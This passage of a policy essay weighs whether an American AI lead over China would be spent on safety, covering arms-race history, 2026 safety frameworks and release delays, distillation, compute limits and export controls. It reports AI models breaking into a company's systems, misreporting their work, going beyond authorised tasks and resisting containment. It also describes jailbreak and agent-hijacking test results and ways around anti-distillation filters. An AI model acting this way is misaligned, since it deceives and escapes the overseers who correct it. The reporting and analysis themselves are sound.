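| Atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945 | Germany was at least two years behind by late 1944 | Germany might be ahead, until the winter of 1944–45 | Carried on, and used the bomb against Japan |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | Four years | Anything from three to 20 years | Offered international control while building more bombs |
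| Long-range missiles, 1957 to 1961 | The Soviet Union tested first, but the United States had ten times as many by 1961 | The Soviet Union was far ahead | Built faster, and kept building after learning the truth |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States was probably ahead | Uncertain, because little was known of Soviet work | Gave up its weapons |

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, wrote in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that they convinced him Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more proof and had it by the end of April 1945.

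The work then sped up. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than after the German surrender. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone. The United States had reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with Germany. It was still at war with Japan, had spent most of two billion dollars, and wanted a test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July. A wartime weapon is an imperfect precedent for AI, because the government wanted the bomb in order to use it. But the case shows that a country which starts to hurry because it fears a rival may find other reasons to hurry once the fear has gone.

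The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs for four years, about twice the lead that Aschenbrenner wants in AI. It didn't know how long the monopoly would last. The scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted three or four years, while Groves spoke of up to 20. Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) describes how badly American intelligence tracked Soviet progress. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test.

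The American government tried to use its lead in nuclear technology to make the technology safer. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

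The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal to secure a lead first and negotiate afterwards, and it failed. To the Soviets, the offer meant giving up their own programme while the Americans kept both their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a better offer would have changed much, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. If Holloway is right, the terms of the offer mattered less than the follower's determination to catch up.

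The United States kept building atomic bombs throughout its long nuclear lead, but losing that lead led it to build more destructive ones. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. They thought the existing stockpile could deter the Soviet Union even if it built a hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them in January 1950, after asking whether the Soviets could build one.

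During the missile gap of the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union but believed it was behind. President Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but within weeks of his taking office his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it didn't exist. The administration expanded the missile programme anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces that number largely to bargaining with the air force and Congress. Correcting the mistake therefore did little to slow the United States down, and it may also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In October 1961 an American official announced how far ahead the United States was, which gave Khrushchev another reason to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

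In June 1962 Kennedy ordered one safety measure, permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The main worry was that allied troops or a rogue officer might fire the weapons, which had little to do with who was ahead in the arms race.

Biological weapons are the only case in which the leader simply stopped. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced them and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) attributes the decision mainly to the weapons' limited military value for a country that had nuclear weapons. They were also cheap, so American work on them risked showing poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction.

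The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States had stopped its own programme, so the outcome resembles the one in race models where the leader pauses and the follower races. Stopping didn't make the United States insecure, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, but it didn't remove the danger either. A country that stopped developing AI would have no such substitute unless nuclear weapons could also deter threats from a rival's AI.

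### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. The gap was still several months, but many investors and politicians briefly believed it had closed.

The deregulation of that year began before R1 could have prompted it. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day R1 was released, fulfilling a promise the Republican party had made in July 2024. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their $500 billion plan for data centres, on January 21, before the markets had reacted to R1.

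R1 had some effect on companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring some releases forward. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said R1 showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted works. Granting either request would have benefited OpenAI even if China had no AI industry, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the national gap and how much from commercial interest.

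In April 2025 the US government required a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip built to comply with earlier export controls, but in July it agreed to let the sales resume. The restriction would probably have lasted longer if the apparent loss of the lead had been the main influence on policy.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. In its framework, Anthropic had promised to stop training if its safety measures didn't keep up with its models, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in a February 2026 update, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the most significant so far. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it didn't make sense to be bound alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

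In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic comes close to promising to use a lead to improve safety. The commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

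The clause applies only under narrow conditions. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. "Competitor" also includes the other top American companies, which are usually within a few months of Anthropic, so a wider gap between countries would make the clause barely more likely to apply.

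Another clause applies even if Anthropic has no lead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if necessary. It also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If it wants to justify going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and the independent trust that oversees it must both approve.

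Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change or be dropped.

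Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too.

The gap between countries affects how soon OpenAI could use its clause. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a dangerous enough Chinese release could meet the first condition. The requirement to stay safer than the other developer would then mean very little, because almost any safeguard is better than one that users can delete. OpenAI would be bound mainly by its own judgement of whether the overall risk would rise. This could happen as soon as open-weight models catch up in the dangerous skill, and Barry put their lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

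Anthropic defends the change to its policy by arguing that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This is a fair argument against an unconditional promise, but it applies to any competitor, American or Chinese, so a company with close domestic rivals can always make it. In July 2026 Anthropic still described the situation as likely but not yet real, which means it had dropped a fixed commitment because of what competitors might do.

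### Releases delayed or stopped in 2026

Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but declined to release it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5, released on June 9, as a related public model with added guardrails. Anthropic therefore held back this class of model for two months while it led in cyber capabilities, as advocates of a long lead hope a leader would.

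The government caused the next delay. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber skills, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence.

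GLM-5.2 appeared during the suspension. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off. Another security researcher worried that defenders would lose track of what the best models could do. OpenAI loosened the restrictions on its own cyber model at about the same time as the government was tightening those on another American company's.

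Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. A spokesman said the government had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls on both models (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

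A specific security worry explains the start of this delay better than the size of the American lead does. Why it ended is less clear. GLM-5.2 may have made officials less patient, but Anthropic and the government were also in intensive talks throughout, and investors were complaining. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that they and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

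OpenAI voluntarily slowed its model development in August. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tests suggested that another, Astra, might be able to carry out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also moved dangerous work into more isolated systems and expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

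This was real safety work, and OpenAI did it while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On simple versions of the race argument, a company in OpenAI's position would not stop. OpenAI gave the break-in and the test results as its reasons, and didn't mention China or claim that it had time to wait.

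In September OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In tests, the model had sometimes misreported what it had done and gone beyond its authorised tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

Commercial interest could have led to the same decision. OpenAI sells these models to businesses, which have their own reasons to avoid software that goes beyond its instructions and misdescribes its work. Rivalry may also have helped to keep the delay short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the two companies as being in a heated battle for business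 customers.

None of these delays clearly used up the national lead. OpenAI's two-week delay would have used about 6% of an eight-month lead if every American developer had stopped work. But Anthropic and Google kept working, so the American lead probably shrank by less.

A company can also hold back a release without slowing down. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic called this standard research practice and had no plans to sell the model. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the model can still speed up the development of its successors and could still escape control.

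In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models as far stronger than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. Many employees doubted that anyone could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Neither company had adopted these views as policy. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed to its own delay in training a recent model.

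The employees feared that executives would put profits first. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. That fear can be about other American companies, which compete for contracts that no Chinese company could take. In late February 2026 the Pentagon cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks within hours.

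### How much a few cases can settle

Counting cases makes the record look more conclusive than it is. If leaders with a comfortable lead put safety first half of the time, the chance that they would fail to do so in three independent cases is one in eight. But the three nuclear cases involve the same government and many of the same officials, and two involve the same rivalry. Together they provide little more evidence than a single case, for which the chance is one in two.

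Nobody has yet observed the case that advocates of a long lead imagine, in which a country or company knows it is a year or two ahead and can make its technology safer by waiting. The United States had such a lead in 1945, but waiting would not have made an atomic bomb much safer for anyone. The AI companies of 2026 could make their models safer by waiting, but their leads were much shorter, especially over each other.

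The public record of the AI cases is skewed as well. A company has more reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model than that it released one despite its doubts. The record can also understate caution, since a company may spend extra weeks on testing and never mention it.

Still, the delays of 2026 followed the discovery of specific problems, and the American lead over China doesn't explain their timing well. A longer national lead would probably make it easier for the government to allow a long pause. It would do much less to encourage an individual company to begin one, because the company's nearest American competitor would be as close as before.

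## What happens to the follower when the leader slows down

Some of China's speed comes from American work, so Chinese developers have less to copy when American companies produce less new work. Amodei's rule that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead doesn't account for this, because it treats the follower's speed as fixed.

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for all the ways a follower gains from the leader's work. The term comes from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another who blocks the wind. An Economist article republished by Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to water-skiers, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

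Suppose Chinese laboratories would be 12 months behind American companies if they relied only on their own work, but drafting always halves that gap, so they are six months behind. If the American companies then stop for four months, the Chinese laboratories' own work reduces the 12 months to eight, and drafting halves that to four. The four-month stop has shortened the American lead by only two months. The American companies could stop for 12 months before the Chinese laboratories caught up, twice as long as the six-month lead suggests.

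If drafting instead gives the follower a head start that it keeps, the lead shrinks by a full month for each month the leader stops. Both effects probably occur, because a follower keeps the skills it has copied but has less left to copy as it catches up.

### The channels of drafting

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the best-documented way a leader's progress reaches the follower. It spares the follower much of the trial and error that the stronger model's maker went through. In a study cited in the Economist article, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

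*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model. The developer can copy the model's step-by-step reasoning, or use the model to write new training examples, remove errors from a data set, or grade another model's work during reinforcement learning.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had sent more than 180 million messages in five months. New models seem especially valuable. When Anthropic released one during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the company switched nearly half its traffic to the new model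 within 24 hours.

Followers also learn which ideas work, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that laboratories that built reasoning models after o1 sometimes needed several times less training compute. The leader can also influence what a follower works on. A source told AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

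Ideas spread in both directions between leaders and followers. American companies read Chinese papers, and researchers move between well-funded and poorer laboratories. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas do much to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

Waiting also makes development cheaper. ChinaTalk points out that leading companies pay a premium for the newest data sets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on how the data are averaged. At those rates, a developer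 that waits six months needs only an eighth to a quarter as much compute. Some of that saving may come from distillation, so it can't simply be added to the gain from distillation.

A follower that steals the leader's model doesn't have to wait for its release. Well-resourced state hackers can already steal a leading model's weights, and AI companies can't stop them, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP).

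### How much drafting is worth

IFP also estimates that distillation cuts the Chinese laboratories' lag by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments with DeepSeek-R1. ChinaTalk reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and capability suggests that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but the measured gap has averaged about seven.

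Sixteen is two doubled three more times, so a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and each is worth 13 ÷ 4, or about 3.3 months. In general,

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio).

If American laboratories gave up half of their compute, their lead would shrink by about 3.3 months. If they gave up three quarters, it would shrink by 6.5 months, the same amount by which distillation is thought to shorten it. 80,000 Hours therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

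The 3.3-month figure is uncertain. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that the United States had about a tenfold compute advantage and an eight-month lead, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven months. Together, these estimates imply that a tenfold advantage gives a 15-month lead, or 4.5 months per doubling. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

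The formula also treats a cut in compute as a single loss, after which both countries advance at the same speed. But Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so halving a company's research compute would slow its research by about 29%. The company would lose 3.5 months of progress in the first year, close to the figure derived from IFP, and another 3.5 months in each further year the cut lasted. On either view, a one-year cut therefore causes a fairly small loss, but the loss from a permanent cut may be large.

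Other estimates of distillation's value are similar. Saif Khan told The Economist that the gap, currently three to six months, could almost double without it. But Khan also co-wrote the IFP report, and both Epoch AI and IFP draw on the R1 experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI says only that distillation may make training several times more efficient. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

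### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Distillation may get too much credit, because copied examples mainly give a model a good start. The largest recent gains in reasoning have come from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, and a developer has to build most of the infrastructure for that itself. When DeepSeek introduced R1, it showed that it could train a reasoning model without any examples of reasoning to imitate, although the result was less polished. If American companies stopped Chinese ones from copying their models' outputs, the Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American developers already do with their own experts. That would be slower and more expensive than distillation.

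In testimony to the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February very mixed, though it accepts that distillation can make catching up in a particular skill much faster.

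CNAS replies that competitive companies would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This shows that distillation is cheaper than the alternatives, but not that Chinese companies couldn't advance without it. CNAS explains that nobody has measured the effect directly because a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

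Distillation probably helps most with coding, which is also an important skill for safety. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax's campaign concentrated on coding by AI agents and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges reported in February. AI research is mostly software work, so a follower that copies coding skill can use it to speed up its own research. It would keep that gain even if the leader then stopped.

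### Limiting compute and automated research

ChinaTalk considers how the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. One way is to limit what companies put into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to do AI research. Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which the government sets thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research, and companies that cross one have incentives to move compute into safety work or serving customers.

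ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The table applies the 3.25-month conversion and shows how the loss depends on the way the limits are written.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Gap if drafting closes half of it | Gap if drafting is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
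| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | None |

Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by between 1.6 and 3.3 months. Cutting compute by three quarters might leave half of the lead or none of it, so anyone who proposes a cut that deep needs to know much more about how the leader's progress speeds up the follower's.

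Limits on automated research are harder to assess, because the conversion comes from a period when people still did most of the research. If full automation made research ten times as fast, a country that banned it could lose its lead within weeks to one that didn't. China might not be able to automate its research so soon, because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. According to The Economist, researchers at Chinese laboratories also suggest that AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. But AI Under Heaven warns that if a Chinese company managed to distil a self-improving system, China would never need to copy the United States again.

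### Holding back releases

The other approach lets companies keep developing at full speed but makes them test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because the frontier advances as fast as before. It expects such delays to preserve, and perhaps widen, the true gap between the two countries' best models.

Chinese developers can distil only the models they can access. ChinaTalk allows two months for the gap between the newest public American model and unreleased ones. Suppose Chinese laboratories on their own would be 15 months behind the unreleased models, and drafting closes half of their distance to the newest public model. That distance is 13 months, so drafting gains them 6.5 months and leaves them 8.5 months behind the unreleased models.

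If the American release delay grows by six months, to eight, the newest public model is only seven months ahead of where Chinese laboratories would be on their own. Drafting then gains them 3.5 months, and the true gap grows by three months, to 11.5. But the public gap shrinks from 6.5 months to 3.5, so news reports would say that China was catching up. If Chinese progress depended entirely on copying, the public gap would stay the same and the true gap would grow by the full six months.

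American companies would lose some revenue if they delayed releasing models, although ChinaTalk doubts that much of it would necessarily go to Chinese companies. Delays would guard against misuse but not against loss of control inside the company, and they would give thieves more time to steal a model before its release.

Combining the two approaches would recover some of the lead lost to limits on compute. If American companies limit their research but keep releasing models promptly, Chinese laboratories still benefit from the research that continues.

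### Anti-distillation defences

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses to answer, so that failed attempts cost money. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data, and The Economist reports that the measures may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

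The amount of data probably fell by more than its usefulness did. If the messages Anthropic counted in September were as long as those in February, they contained about 1.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 17 to 45 billion, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Copying a frontier model would take far more, and hidden reasoning makes each token less useful, but even a 99% cut would leave some useful data.

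Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude. Some of them also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect, because a customer has to see the code a model writes and most of the actions it takes. A distiller can then run the code to check that it works.

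Developers may not be able to see some campaigns. CNAS points out that Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service not to share their inputs and the model's outputs with the developer. Chinese companies can also distil from one another, so one successful campaign can help several of them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that industry defences are necessary but not sufficient, and calls for government help.

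Better defences against distillation would affect Chinese companies unequally. Interconnected argues that the large technology companies have their own data and need distillation much less than independent laboratories. It adds that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging over 151 million messages with Claude in three months, so at least one of them apparently finds distillation useful.

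Stopping distillation completely would not necessarily let the United States pause for longer. By IFP's figures, the gap would eventually grow from 6.5 months to 13. But a follower that depended only on its own work would no longer slow down when the leader did. Each month of pause would then shrink the lead by a full month, and China would catch up after 13 months. If drafting closes half of the distance, as in the earlier example, the existing 6.5-month lead would also last 13 months. A larger gap would still give everyone else more warning of dangerous capabilities, and it would allow a longer pause if followers keep most of what they copy.

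### Export controls and rented chips

American export controls are the main reason for the difference in computing power. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. They attribute the smaller gap in access to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, about two thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

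Chinese factories can't easily fill the shortfall. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of the advanced chips from China's SMIC worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's software was also less stable than Nvidia's. Production has changed since then, but memory remains a problem. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese-made memory went into only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

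Enforcing export controls can work. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they can't import. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and take it home. The White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

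In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware expects tighter controls and the crackdown on distillation to widen the gap, currently three to six months, to as much as nine. The rule was weeks old in early December, so nobody could yet separate its effect from those of earlier enforcement and better defences.

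Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because small models absorb less of what a strong one can do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Fist and colleagues think tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage to well over 100 times. In the best case, these controls and measures against distillation could together extend the lead to more than two years.

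### Whether isolation would make China more inventive

Some Chinese executives already want to stop relying on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation from outside models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, but would hardly let it surpass Claude. The Information reported that ByteDance also wanted to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had banned distillation from closed models since 2023, so the announcement may have changed less than it seemed to.

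Chris Miller's book *Chip War* describes how Soviet officials ordered engineers to copy an American microchip exactly, which Miller thinks kept the Soviet chip industry permanently in second place. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. If Miller and Liang are right, American companies could be helping to keep China second by letting it copy them.

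Innovation still requires experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI finds that the companies with the most compute have made many of the most notable advances, and sees no reason to expect companies with less to innovate faster. ByteDance's experience so far supports this, since Zhang acknowledged that the company was falling behind because it did without distillation. ByteDance can afford to wait because it earns money from other businesses, but many of its smaller rivals can't.

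The Chinese government has not forced the others to follow ByteDance. In August the Communist Party's magazine *Qiushi* defended distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI open to the world. The government also wants self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, and Alexander argues that China has repeatedly copied foreign technology and then made better versions. Cutting off China's access to American models and chips would therefore probably slow it for some years. But if China no longer copied American technology, it would have less reason to slow down when the United States did, and a better chance of eventually overtaking it.

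### What safety work costs

Many AI safety proposals would barely reduce the United States' lead. In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American safety bills in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The bills required companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether models could help with mass-casualty attacks.

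Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, were doing similar tests on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the likely $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told Alexander that delay, staff and added complexity would raise this to about 1% of the training cost. Outside audits and checks on where chips are might add another 1%, and the combined 2% would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times.

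On the 3.25-month conversion, that costs about three days of lead. The slowdowns proposed in 2026 would cost much more.

| Measure | Change in American compute advantage | Lead lost, before any effect of drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and chip location checks | 10 to 9.8 times | 3 days |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to all computing costs | 10 to 8.3 times | 0.9 months |
| Giving up half of all compute | 10 to 5 times | 3.3 months |
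| Letting smuggling continue | 31 to 10 times | 5.3 months |
| Selling China advanced chips | 10 to about 2 times | 7.5 months |

The 20% is how much OpenAI's extra monitoring added to the work it covered in August 2026. The last two rows use IFP's projections, as quoted by Alexander, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The full loss would appear only if the same pattern continued for years and the new chips came to outnumber the old ones.

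Alexander's 1% figure is therefore a fair answer to people who say that safety testing would lose the race, but it doesn't apply to pacing. A pause delays development, and so does a test if work on the next model has to wait for it. Waiting two weeks in every four-month development cycle would take up about an eighth of the time, however little the test cost. Alexander acknowledges that future rules could be strict enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps when China has solved its chip shortage.

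Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Better data-centre security makes models harder to steal, and location checks on chips make them harder to smuggle. If those checks stopped all smuggling, the table implies that they would add more than 50 times as much to the lead as the whole package of testing and audits would take away.

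## Whether it would be more dangerous for China to catch up

Giving up part of the American lead is a problem only if it matters who catches up. If a Canadian company closed the same gap, American companies would be under much the same pressure to hurry, but few people would expect tyranny or war to result. People who think China's progress is especially dangerous point to its companies' weaker safeguards, their practice of publishing model weights, and the government they answer to.

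### How Chinese models do in safety tests

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing requests. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in this test, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

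The 94% figure describes how the model behaves for someone who downloads it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself, so the result doesn't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders use them through services that may add filters. The comparison therefore reflects both how companies train their models and how they deploy them. Compliance is also less dangerous in a weaker model, and the best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than DeepSeek's best.

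Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

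Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a similar weakness. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found the model failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than CAISI's own tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of the testers' 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public agent-hijacking methods worked on it, although it withstood fewer rounds of tailored attacks than closed American models did.

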